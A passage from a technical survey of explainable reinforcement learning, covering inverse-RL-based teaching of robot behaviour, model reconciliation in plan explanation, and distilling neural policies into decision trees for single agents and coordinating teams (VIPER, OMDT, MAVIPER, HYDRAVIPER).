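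After a demonstration, the program multiplies the probability of each particle that violates the resulting inequality by *e*^(−κ*d*), where *d* is the particle's distance from satisfying the inequality and κ sets how steeply the probability falls with distance. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The program treats test answers the same way, so a wrong answer makes the beliefs that would have led to it more probable.

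Suppose there are three particles, in which mud costs 3, 5 and 10 steps, and κ is 10. The learner sees the robot drive through mud to avoid a four-step detour. In a test with another four-step detour, the learner then wrongly predicts that the robot will go round:

| | Mud costs 3 | Mud costs 5 | Mud costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the demonstration | 54% | 33% | 13% |
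| After the wrong answer | 35% | 47% | 18% |

The most probable belief is now that mud counts as five steps, so the program can choose a demonstration that corrects that belief. The 2022 version would have ruled out the second and third beliefs after the demonstration, and could not have accounted for the wrong answer.

After a wrong answer, the learner sees the correct route next to their own, then a new demonstration of the same point, then another test. If they get that wrong too, they take more tests with feedback until they get one right.

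Lee and colleagues compared three groups of 68 people learning the delivery and skateboard tasks. One group saw only demonstrations, one also took tests with feedback, and one had the full procedure. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. The researchers measured *regret*, the difference in reward between the route a participant predicted and the robot's best route. Regret averaged 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full procedure. Most of the 43% reduction between demonstrations only and the full procedure came from the harder skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

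This doesn't show that tracking the learner's beliefs helped. The group that saw only demonstrations had no practice at predicting routes, which the final test measured. The group with tests and feedback did have practice, and the difference between its results and the full procedure's was not statistically significant. To isolate the effect of the particle filter, a study would have to give two groups the same amount of extra teaching and use the filter to choose the content for only one of them.

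Participants' sense of how well they understood the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups, although their predictions did. Asking people whether they understand an agent is therefore a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried a technique from mathematics teaching in which students correct a worked example that contains a common mistake. One group saw a wrong route that many people had predicted in an earlier study, explained the error and gave the correct route. A second group predicted a route and explained their reasoning, and a control group only predicted. The study had 39 participants, and the groups didn't differ significantly on any measure. The two groups that wrote explanations improved between a test on the first day and another a day or so later, while the control group got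 slightly worse, and Narayan sees this as a trend towards better retention. But only 30 people returned for the second test, and differences of this size could easily be chance.

### Whether people and agents fit the model

Narayan's study is more informative about whether people reason the way IRL assumes. Two coders sorted 363 written explanations from the 25 people in the groups that had to give them. Fifteen people reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, as in "Grabbing green would significantly increase the distance". Four mostly restated the task, three mostly commented on how well they understood it, two mostly copied earlier demonstrations, and one fitted none of these types. The 15 generally predicted the robot's routes better than the others. As Narayan acknowledges, this might be because the reasoning works or because people who are good at the task tend to reason that way. A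 program that models every observer as an IRL learner would have been wrong about ten of these 25 people.

The model also assumes that the observer knows which features matter. Lee and colleagues told their participants what the features were, but someone watching a robot in a warehouse might think it avoids dark patches of floor. If darkness isn't one of the features, no set of weights represents this belief, and the program can't choose a demonstration to correct it. It may be necessary to tell people the features first, or to ask what they think the robot is responding to.

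Someone who knows the exact weights can still make a mistake in working out the best route. The particle filter treats that mistake as a wrong belief about the weights, which leads to another lesson on the penalty for mud. This may be part of why the skateboard task was harder, since the value of fetching the skateboard depends on both the distance to it and the distance from there to the goal.

The agent must also fit the model. The robots in these studies followed the best policy for a small grid. A neural policy might go round mud in one place and through it in another for no reason that the features capture, and then there may be no set of weights that explains its behaviour. It makes sense to test for this before using the method on a trained agent, by collecting inequalities from many of its decisions and having a solver check whether any weights other than all zeros satisfy them. If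 none do, demonstrations will teach people a rule that the agent doesn't follow.

Even a perfect observer watching a perfect agent can remain uncertain about the weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that different reward functions can lead to exactly the same best behaviour, so nobody can tell them apart by watching it. This matters only when the reward functions lead to different predictions, as they may in a new situation. After the two demonstrations above, an observer might settle on a weight of 2.5 steps for each patch of mud. Suppose the robot then meets three patches in a row, which it could avoid with eight extra steps. The observer expects it to drive through, because 3 × 2.5 is less than 8, but the robot goes round, because its actual weight is 3 and 3 × 3 is more than 8.

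Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that combining information from several environments reduces this ambiguity, which is a reason to vary the layouts. If a mistaken prediction would be dangerous in a particular situation, demonstrating that situation directly is safer than relying on people to infer what the agent will do there.

### Working out what a person doesn't know

A robot can also use IRL to interpret a person's actions. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people who act badly are reasoning well but don't know about some of the rewards. Their system, RARE, trains a policy for each combination of rewards that a person might know about and finds the policy that best matches the person's actions.

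Suppose one corner of a grid is worth 10 points and another is worth 100. Someone who heads for the first corner probably doesn't know about the second. RARE simulates what the person would do after learning about each missing reward, and picks the one that would improve their result most. It also weighs the benefit of telling them against the interruption.

In the test, 26 people each filled in a colour version of Sudoku with a robot. When someone was about to make a move that would leave the puzzle unsolvable, the robot warned them. It also told some participants which rule they would end up breaking. Eight out of ten games failed when the robot gave only the warning, and two out of ten failed when it also gave the reason. Several people who received no reason wrote that they hadn't believed the robot.

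The difference is large for such a small study, but it mainly shows that people are more likely to follow a warning that comes with a reason. It is weaker evidence that RARE can identify missing knowledge, because the participants had learned both rules and solved practice puzzles before the game. Most of them probably knew the rules but failed to see where their move would lead.

Inferences about people are also less reliable than inferences about a robot with a known policy. Skalse and Abate argue that every simple model of how people's preferences lead to their actions is somewhat wrong, and they cite experiments in which such errors led to large mistakes about the preferences. For example, most IRL methods assume that people discount later rewards at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that they don't. The person who heads for the 10 points may know about the 100 but prefer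 the closer reward, and a robot could avoid correcting them by mistake if it asked first.

RARE also becomes impractical as tasks grow, because ten rewards already give 1,024 combinations. It looks only for rewards the person has missed, not ones they have imagined. Tabrez and Hayes, in *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that the system can explain the person's mistake but not the robot's own policy, because training merges the risks and rewards into a single number.

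A later system called SPEAR also chooses how to word the correction. In the main example of Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, a visitor has to leave a burning building, and "There's a fire near Conference Room 3" is no help to someone who doesn't know where that room is. SPEAR has a list of phrases, each describing part of the building, and chooses the set that minimises

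(total cost of the phrases) + *L* × (overlap between the phrases and the safe route).

The chosen phrases must cover every dangerous place that the visitor needs to avoid, and *L* is a large number. Suppose the cost is the number of words, the fire is in the central hallway and the safe route runs through the north of the building. "The central hallway is on fire" has a cost of 6. "The north half of the building is on fire" has a cost of 9, plus the large penalty, because it would scare the visitor away from the safe route.

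The phrase SPEAR chooses can be partly false. If only one end of the hallway is burning, SPEAR may still describe the whole hallway as on fire, because this gets the visitor to the exit. That is reasonable in an emergency, but a firefighter who heard the same message might wrongly rule out a usable hallway. An explanation designed to change what people do therefore needs a separate check for accuracy.

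### Correcting the observer's model of the task

Observers can be wrong about more than rewards. They may have an old map or misunderstand what an action does. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) consider a robot whose plan is the best one according to its own model of the task but looks poor according to the observer's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the observer's model that makes the plan the best one there too. They call this *model reconciliation*.

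Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, drives to the destination and puts the block down. An observer who thinks that tucking in the arm is a waste of time is missing three facts:

1. Fetch can drive only with its arm tucked in.
2. Fetch can drive only with its torso lowered.
3. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The first fact alone makes the plan the best one in the observer's model, so it is the shortest complete explanation. To find it, the program starts from the observer's model and tries corrections until the plan is the best one.

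A complete explanation can stop working when the observer learns more. Someone who knows the first fact and later hears the second will think the plan is missing a step, because they don't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. Giving the first and third facts together avoids this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if learning the remaining facts can't undo it. Monotonic explanations matter more for a robot that works with the same person for months than for one that answers a single question.

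The robot could also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the observer expects, but this can raise the cost of its plan. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) used a simulated search-and-rescue task in which rubble had made the human commander's map out of date. On average, the robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the map. Plans that already made sense on the old map had a cost of 16.

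The same study tested whether people find such explanations natural. When 12 people had to justify the robot's plans to a teammate with the wrong map, most corrected every difference between the maps. Another ten were told to say as little as possible and mostly gave the shortest complete explanation. In a second experiment, 27 people judged whether the robot's plans were the best available, and those who asked for an explanation were usually right. But people also asked for one about a third of the time when the plan was already the best on their own map. The theory predicts that no explanation is necessary in such cases because it assumes people can see at once which plan is best.

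*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether the plan being explained has to be the best one, and points out that no algorithm can always determine the best plan for systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change. There may also be more than one shortest explanation, and people may not find them equally useful. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a study in which people valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory.

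The biggest practical obstacle is that the method needs the observer's model as an input. Krarup and colleagues mention a later version that produces explanations valid for a whole set of models that the observer might have. Another solution is to infer the misunderstanding from the person's question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do this for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model checks the robot's records in order:

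1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Is the action in fact possible right now?
3. Has the robot located the object in the room?
4. Is some condition for the action missing, or has the robot never learned the action?

The robot takes its explanation from the first check that accounts for the problem. The user can then correct the robot, for example by replying that the microwave is open when the robot says it is closed, and the robot changes its record. The original form of model reconciliation corrects only the person, even though the robot may be wrong.

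Besch and colleagues ran 40 test cases three times each. The system was right every time when the problem was an object the robot hadn't located, and 79% of the time when the problem was a missing condition. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, and adding a short dictionary of these names raised accuracy on missing conditions to 92%. A vision-language model that saw the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users. The system can also respond only after someone notices a problem and asks, so a user who wrongly expects the robot to stop at a kerb may not ask until it has failed to stop.

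## Turning a neural policy into a decision tree

People can read an agent's rule directly from a decision tree, whereas they have to infer it from demonstrations. A *decision-tree policy* is a series of yes/no tests, each usually comparing one feature of the state with a threshold. Each answer leads either to another test or to a *leaf*, which contains an action. The *depth* of a tree is the largest number of tests on the way to any leaf, so a tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests and eight leaves.

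*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a tiger chases a randomly moving antelope around a five-by-five grid. The paper's decision tree, of depth 3, chooses the tiger's move for all 625 combinations of positions. For example, if the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is far to the right, the tiger closes the horizontal gap.

Investigators usually train the decision tree to imitate the trained network, using states labelled with the actions the network outputs for them. A standard algorithm called CART tries every feature and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this on each side of the split until the tree reaches its size limit.

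### Why plain imitation fails

The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, records the network's actions in the states it visits and fits a tree to this record. A tree that agrees with the network in 99% of the recorded states will still make at least one mistake in about 63% of 100-step runs, and a mistake can take the agent into a state that the network never visited.

For example, a network that always keeps a robot in the middle of a corridor produces no recordings of the robot near a wall. If the tree lets the robot drift towards the wall, it will output an action that suited some other position, and the robot may drift further. The 99% figure doesn't cover these states because it comes from the network's runs.

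One remedy is to disturb the network while recording it, so the data include recoveries. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree of depth 7 that learned to balance a pendulum from such recordings. A more common remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which puts the tree in control, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 trees, linear formulas and small networks to trained agents. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, the policies from DAgger earned more reward than those from behaviour cloning.

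### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements with the network as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which also considers what a mistake would cost:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
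3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Give each example the weight V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*), and draw a training set in which examples with higher weights appear more often.
5. Fit a new tree with CART, and return to step 1.
6. After the last round, run all the trees and keep the one with the highest return.

V(*s*) is the network's estimate of the return from state *s*, and min Q(*s*, *a*) is the lowest Q-value of any action in that state. If the Q-values are 10, 9 and −20, the weight is 10 − (−20) = 30. If they are 10, 9.5 and 9, the weight is 1.

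The weights matter most when a tree is too small to copy everything. Suppose a robot can go left, straight on or right, and the data contain 100 states of three kinds:

| Situation | States | Left | Straight on | Right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase ahead, destination beyond it | 10 | 10 | −20 | 9 | 30 |
| Open hall, destination ahead | 60 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Open hall, destination on the right | 30 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 1 |

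A tree with a single test has two leaves, so it can use only two of the three actions. Without weights, CART tests whether the destination is on the right. With weights, it tests for the staircase:

| Tree | Disagrees with the network in | Fidelity | Total weight of the mistakes | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the destination is on the right, go right; otherwise go straight on | 10 states by the staircase | 90% | 300 | 300 |
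| If there is a staircase ahead, go left; otherwise go straight on | 30 states in the hall | 70% | 30 | 15 |

The first tree has the higher fidelity, but it drives the robot down the stairs.

The weight only roughly measures how much reward a mistake loses. It is calculated for the worst action, so if the tree turned right at the staircase, it would lose 1 point but the mistake would still have a weight of 30. The Q-values are also calculated as if the network takes over again after the mistake, but the tree stays in control and may make further mistakes. Networks trained by proximal policy optimisation have no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then depends on how much more probable the network's chosen action is than its least probable one.

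They also constructed an extreme case in which the policy with higher fidelity has the lower return. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares, and the best policy is to walk left and turn off just before the end, where there is a large reward. A policy that always walks left disagrees with the best policy at only one square but gets no reward. Always walking right disagrees with it almost everywhere, yet leads to a reward at the other end that is nearly as large.

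VIPER's best-known result was on the video game *Pong*. The network's input was the screen image, while the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes (384 tests and 385 leaves) achieved the perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, the VIPER tree had 127 nodes and the DAgger tree had 3,459. Later work often built on VIPER, including *MAVIPER* (2022), which extended it to teams of agents.

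Later evidence for the weighting is mixed. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that on the standard version of *Pong*, trees of a given size did about equally well with and without the weighting. One possible reason they give is that their trees could compare two features in one test. In the larger comparison from 2025, the weighted method did best on Atari games. Anyone who already has Q-values can easily try both.

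### Reading, editing and checking a tree

A tree also makes counterfactuals easy to compute. To find the nearest state in which the agent would act differently, a program can go through every leaf with a different action, calculate how far the current state would have to move to reach it, and take the smallest distance. With a neural policy, finding that state requires a search that may miss it. Bastani and colleagues calculated the distance for the 769-node *Pong* tree in less than three seconds per state. When they used a verification tool to do the same for a neural network that played the game, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

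They also tried to prove that a tree would never lose a simplified *Pong* in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games. Each leaf fixes the action, so linear equations describe how the ball and paddle move. A solver can therefore search for a starting position from which the ball gets past the paddle, and if none exists, the tree can't lose.

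The solver showed that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found the region where the tree chose badly and added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, and each check took less than five seconds. The original network didn't make this mistake, but there was no practical way to find out whether it made others.

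Such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for the full Atari game, so they could not check whether the tree always wins. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, they used a linear approximation of the physics and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

Editing can also bring a policy into line with what experts are willing to defend, though this may reduce performance. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide when a Belgian offshore wind farm should produce less than it had sold, which can earn money when the grid has a surplus. They then fitted trees and another kind of readable model, an *additive model*, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs.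 A person can plot each curve and term.

Reading the additive model revealed a rule that the researchers considered unjustified. If the farm had produced more than planned so far in a 15-minute period, the model raised its output target, even when the surplus came from a forecasting error and the grid didn't need the power. They restricted the rule to times when the farm was already holding back production. The model with this and other changes based on expert knowledge had higher costs than the original:

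| Controller | Fit to the network (R²) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 |
| Price threshold, common in the industry | – | 1.47 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Additive model, before the experts' changes | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Additive model, after the changes | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| The same, trained with weights | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Network | – | 0.21 |

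The costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity for each 15-minute period, and R² is 1 for a perfect copy. The weights in the second-to-last row serve much the same purpose as VIPER's, because they give more influence to decisions with more money at stake. They lowered the cost from 0.63 to 0.58 without improving the fit, so comparing the fit alone would have missed the benefit. All the figures come from simulations with real data, and none of these controllers has run the wind farm.

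### Growing, optimising and pruning trees

A decision tree can also be learned directly, without a network to imitate. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) grows a tree while the agent learns. The tree starts as a single leaf, so the agent at first treats every state alike. For each leaf, the algorithm stores a Q-value for every action and estimates how much the return would rise if a test split the leaf in two. It adds the test with the largest estimated gain once that gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly while the tree stays the same and returns to its starting value after each split.

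They compared this with an older method that adds tests wherever a leaf's Q-values seem to come from two different distributions. In a task where a robot drives round obstacles to a goal, the older method's trees had 194 nodes on average and a reward of −75.7, while the new method's trees had 20 nodes and a reward of −18.6. When the researchers tuned the new method to produce smaller trees, the trees had only 7 nodes, but one run in ten failed to learn a good policy. They gave detailed results for only this task and did not compare the trees with a neural network.

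Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, give a reason to avoid imitation when the tree must be small. In their main example, an agent must cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares without falling into holes, but it sometimes slips sideways. The best unrestricted policy often goes through the right side of the lake. A VIPER tree of depth 3 can't imitate that policy closely enough to get there, yet it uses some of its eight leaves to copy the policy's actions there. It then has too few leaves for the left side, where the agent falls into holes.

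Their method, OMDT, gives the whole problem to a solver, which chooses the tests and leaf actions together to maximise the return when the agent follows the tree. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, OMDT scored 0.68 on the large lake and VIPER scored 0.19. Over 13 problems, with trees of depth 3 and a two-hour limit, OMDT did better than VIPER on eight, tied on three and did worse on two. It did most clearly worse at tic-tac-toe, scoring 0.43 to VIPER's 0.80. That was the largest problem, with 2,424 states, and the solver needed more than two hours. OMDT also needs the exact probability of every outcome of every action, while VIPER can learn from a simulator.

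SPOT, the method of Xiong and colleagues, makes this approach faster by splitting the problem into rounds. In each round, it calculates the value of every state under the current tree, then finds the tree that looks best given those values. On a problem with 4,093 states, finding the tree for one round took 16 seconds on ten processor cores, compared with over three hours for a general-purpose solver.

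SPOT improves speed more consistently than it improves return. With trees of depth 3 and an hour of computing, it beat OMDT's return on five of nine problems and lost on four. It did better on some of the larger problems when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. The paper reports improvements of 506% and 1,202% for this version, but both are relative to scores close to zero. The 506% improvement is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, which is negligible when the scores on some other problems reach 1. The 1,202% improvement, from 0.05 to 0.64, is substantial.

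It is also possible to start with a large imitation tree and prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, count how often the agent passes through each node, remove the least-used ones, and run the tree again. If the reward has fallen too far, they restore the nodes and try removing fewer at once. Their results for landing a simulated spacecraft include:

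| Leaves | Reward (± spread) | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 ± 96 | 90% |
| 126 | 164 ± 150 | 62% |
| 116 | 138 ± 164 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 ± 91 | 78% |
| 31 | 168 ± 157 | 64% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, but the best score among many pruned trees is partly luck. The chosen tree should therefore be tested again on new runs, as Kohler and colleagues did with the policies they selected. Rarely used nodes can also prevent accidents, and the reward check protects them only if the dangerous situation comes up during testing.

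### Deploying the tree or keeping the network

A good tree can replace the network or be used to explain the network's actions. If the tree runs the agent, it can't be wrong about which tests led to an action, because the tree is the policy. A tree with 95% fidelity that only explains the network will give the wrong action for about five steps in every 100. These errors are likely to be near the boundaries between actions, where people are also most likely to ask why the agent didn't do something else.

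A program can catch these errors by comparing the tree's action with the network's and withholding the explanation when they differ. But the tree can also choose the same action as the network for a different reason. If the door on the short corridor is usually open in the afternoon, the tree might test the time of day while the network responds to the door. Their actions would match until someone locked the door one afternoon. Because the two can differ, a proof that the tree is safe doesn't show that the network is safe.

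The intended use also affects how to train the tree. VIPER is designed for a tree that will run the agent, so it collects states that the tree visits and accepts many disagreements that barely affect the return to avoid one that would lower it a lot. A tree that only explains the network has to be right in the states that the network visits, so it should be trained on recordings of the network, and its fidelity in those states matters more than its return. A high return can even be a sign of imperfect fidelity. In one of Ringer and Tokic's tasks, a tree earned 233 points and the network it imitated earned 149. That tree may be better at the task, but it must behave differently from the network somewhere.

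Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for readable models rather than explanations of unreadable ones. As Vos and Verwer summarise the case, an after-the-fact explanation can't capture the model's full complexity and may mislead people, and a readable model doesn't always perform worse. Their own results support the point about performance for small problems. Trees with at most seven tests came close to the best possible return in 8 of 13 environments. In one of them, an exact copy of the best policy needed 68 tests, but a tree with seven performed equally well.

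Readable models often lose performance on harder tasks. Even with up to 1,024 leaves, Ringer and Tokic's trees earned 5,023 and 1,815 points on two simulated walking robots, compared with the networks' 8,898 and 3,917. Trees can also control machinery less smoothly. The pendulum tree switched abruptly between a few fixed outputs, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* warns that this could wear out real hardware.

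Trees that perform nearly as well as a network may be too large to read. On the first of those walking robots, a tree by Bastani and colleagues came within 5% of its network's reward but had 9,757 nodes. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees have about 1,800 tests each at depth 15. A solver can handle a tree of that size, and a person can follow the 15 or fewer tests behind one decision, but nobody can understand the whole policy. Roth and colleagues mention an early chess program that gave a full decision tree as its explanation, which chess experts found hard to understand.

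Kohler and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's point that a compact neural network can be easier to read as a whole than a deep tree. They compared policies without human readers by measuring how long each one took to compute an action and how much memory it used. No type of model was best for every task. A tree offered the best compromise for *Pong* and a small network for landing a spacecraft, but none of the small models could solve the submarine game *Seaquest*. Computing time and memory are only proxies for human understanding, as is size, the only measure of readability Ringer and Tokic used.

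Whether a readable model gives up too much performance therefore has to be tested for each task. The right comparison may be with what operators would otherwise use, rather than with the best network. According to Bruninx and colleagues, operators rarely use learned controllers of this kind because nobody can inspect them, so the practical alternative is the price threshold. The threshold cuts costs by 54%, the depth-3 tree by 77%, the edited additive model with weights by 82% and the network by 93%.

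### Agents that see images or read text

A readable tree for an agent that sees images needs a list of meaningful features, because a test on a single pixel means little to a person. The *Pong* tree from VIPER received positions and speeds that a separate program had extracted from the screen. Kohler and colleagues used a tool that reads the coordinates of objects directly from an Atari game's memory. Their trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight games. The trees needed to test the difference between two coordinates, such as how far the ball is above the paddle, because trees that tested one coordinate at a time scored far below the networks. A robot with a camera has no game memory to read, so it would need an object detector, and a tree can't show when the detector has made a mistake.

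In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) use a neural network to compress four video frames into 16 numbers, which the decision tree then tests. The first test in one of their *Ms. Pac-Man* trees is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Their comprehension test asked people to work out the agent's action from the readable policy, which doesn't require knowing what the features mean, such as whether feature 12 has anything to do with ghosts.

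All the agents in these studies received numbers or images. A tree for an agent that reads text would need named features too, such as whether a customer has asked for a refund or whether the order is more than 30 days old. A language model could fill these in, but its errors would become errors in the explanation. A leaf of the tree could also specify which tool to use, but something else would have to write the message.

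## Decision trees for several agents that must coordinate

Agents that work together can each have their own decision tree. For example, a separate neural network might control the traffic lights at each junction along a main road, and an engineer might want to replace each network with a tree short enough to check. The engineer could apply VIPER to each network separately, so that each tree copies its network most closely where a mistake would do the most harm. However, the resulting trees can fail as a team even if each works well individually.

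While VIPER fits a tree for one agent, all the other agents still run on neural networks, so the tree learns to work with partners that rarely make mistakes. Once every agent runs on a tree, each agent's partners also make mistakes, which can lead to situations that never came up in training.

*MAVIPER*, the paper that extended VIPER to teams, shows that separately trained trees can fail to coordinate in a game called physical deception. Two defenders have to cover two targets, only one of which is real, while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. When one defender used a separately trained tree of depth 6 and the other kept its network, they succeeded at least 75% as often as two networks. But two separately trained trees of depth 4 covered both targets in only 32% of games, compared with 90% for two networks. Jointly trained trees of depth 4 succeeded in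 76% of games, so the smaller size of the trees isn't the main reason for the drop.

The decision trees of both separately trained defenders relied mostly on the position of the real target. This made the defenders less likely to cover the other target and made it easier for the adversary to guess which was real. The jointly trained defenders usually concentrated on one target each.

This kind of failure can occur even when fidelity is high. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, five drones must capture three targets, and each drone's tree agrees with its network 97.9% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of the five trees would disagree with its network in about 10% of steps. But 68% of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% occurred within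 two squares of another drone. Collisions were about as rare with the trees as with the networks (0.3% versus 0.2%), but the estimated chance of capturing all three targets in time was lower with the trees (43.8% versus 48.2%).

### Three ways to train a team of trees

*MAVIPER* introduced two algorithms. The simpler one, IVIPER, runs VIPER's loop for one agent at a time, with networks controlling the others. It weights each state by how much the agent would lose by taking its worst action while the others follow their networks. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best alongside those networks.

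This is a reasonable method if only one agent needs a tree or if the agents don't need to coordinate. The other algorithm, also called MAVIPER, trains all the trees together:

1. Run the latest trees together, so that the data include situations caused by the partners' mistakes.
2. Label each state with the networks' actions.
3. For each agent, weight each state by how much its worst action would lose, averaged over everything the other agents might do.
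4. Grow the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, predict what every agent's finished tree will do in each state, and discard the states in which more than one tree will be wrong.
5. After the last round, keep the set of trees that does best as a team.

The prediction in step 4 is slow because the trees are still unfinished. For each state, MAVIPER follows a tree as far as it has grown, trains a complete tree on the data at that point and uses the complete tree's prediction.

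Chen, Milani and colleagues wanted coordinated trees without this cost. Their algorithm, HYDRAVIPER, which Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, describe, coordinates the training data instead of the growth of the trees:

1. Run the networks in the first round and the latest trees in later rounds, and label the states as before.
2. Give each state a single weight for the whole team.
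3. Draw one training set for the team using these weights, and fit each agent's tree to it separately, using only what that agent can observe.
4. Count the states in which the team's choice makes almost no difference. In the next round, record only enough new runs to replace them.
5. After the last round, use a bandit algorithm, described below, to choose among the teams from all the rounds.

Step 4 saves part of a fixed budget of runs for later rounds. Early trees are poor and often reach states that the final team would never visit, so runs with later trees provide more useful data.

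The weight in step 2 is proportional to

Q̄(*o*, *a*\*) − min Q̄(*o*, *a*).

Here *o* is what all the agents observe, *a*\* is the combination of actions that the networks would take, and Q̄ is the average of the team members' Q-values. The minimum is over every combination of actions *a* that the team could take. Agents outside the team take the actions their networks would take.

### When individual and team weights disagree

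Suppose two warehouse robots share a reward and have the same Q-values. If a trolley starts rolling towards the stairs, both networks would move to block it, although one robot is nearly as good as two. If there are two parcels to collect, each robot has to fetch its own. The Q-values and the resulting weights are:

| Situation | Both robots right | One right | Neither right | IVIPER weight | MAVIPER weight | HYDRAVIPER weight |
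|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling trolley | 10 | 9 | −20 | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| Two parcels | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

For the trolley, IVIPER's weight is 10 − 9 = 1, because a partner that acts like its network will block the trolley anyway. HYDRAVIPER's is 10 − (−20) = 30, because in the worst combination neither robot blocks it. MAVIPER's is 15, the average of the 1 point a robot's mistake loses if its partner blocks the trolley and the 29 points it loses if the partner doesn't.

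Suppose each tree is so small that it can copy its network in only one of the two situations. With IVIPER's weights, both trees learn to collect parcels, so neither robot blocks the trolley, and the team loses 30 points each time a trolley rolls away. With the team weights, both trees learn to block the trolley, and the team loses 8 points each time there are parcels to collect.

The team would do better still if one robot learned about the trolley and the other about the parcels, because it would then lose only 1 point and 4 points. The weights alone can't produce this division of labour, since they are the same for both robots. MAVIPER's filter could even do harm here, because it discards the states in which both trees will be wrong, and in those states one correct tree would stop the trolley. The filter makes more sense when one agent's action is useless without the other's, as when two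 robots have to lift a heavy box.

### Large teams and the choice of the final trees

The team weight takes more computation as the team grows, because the number of combinations of actions multiplies with each agent. Seven junctions in the German city of Ingolstadt have 1,944 combinations. HYDRAVIPER can split the agents into groups of neighbours, which reduced the number to 72 for the larger group and cut the running time by 20% without making the queues longer. But the weights for each group and the choice of the final trees both assume, as IVIPER does, that the agents outside the group act like their networks. The split therefore works best where the agents affect each other least.

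HYDRAVIPER produces a team of trees in every round and then has to find the best one. Testing them all equally would waste runs on teams that are clearly bad. A *bandit algorithm*, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, tests each team a few times and then gives each further run to the team with the highest value of

average return + √(*c* ln *B* / *n*).

*B* is the total number of test runs, *n* is the number the team has had, and *c* controls how much the algorithm favours teams with few runs. With *B* = 1,000 and *c* = 4, a team that averages 8.0 over 100 runs scores 8.5, and a team that averages 7.5 over 20 runs scores 8.7. The second team gets the next run despite its lower average, because its true average is less certain and might be higher.

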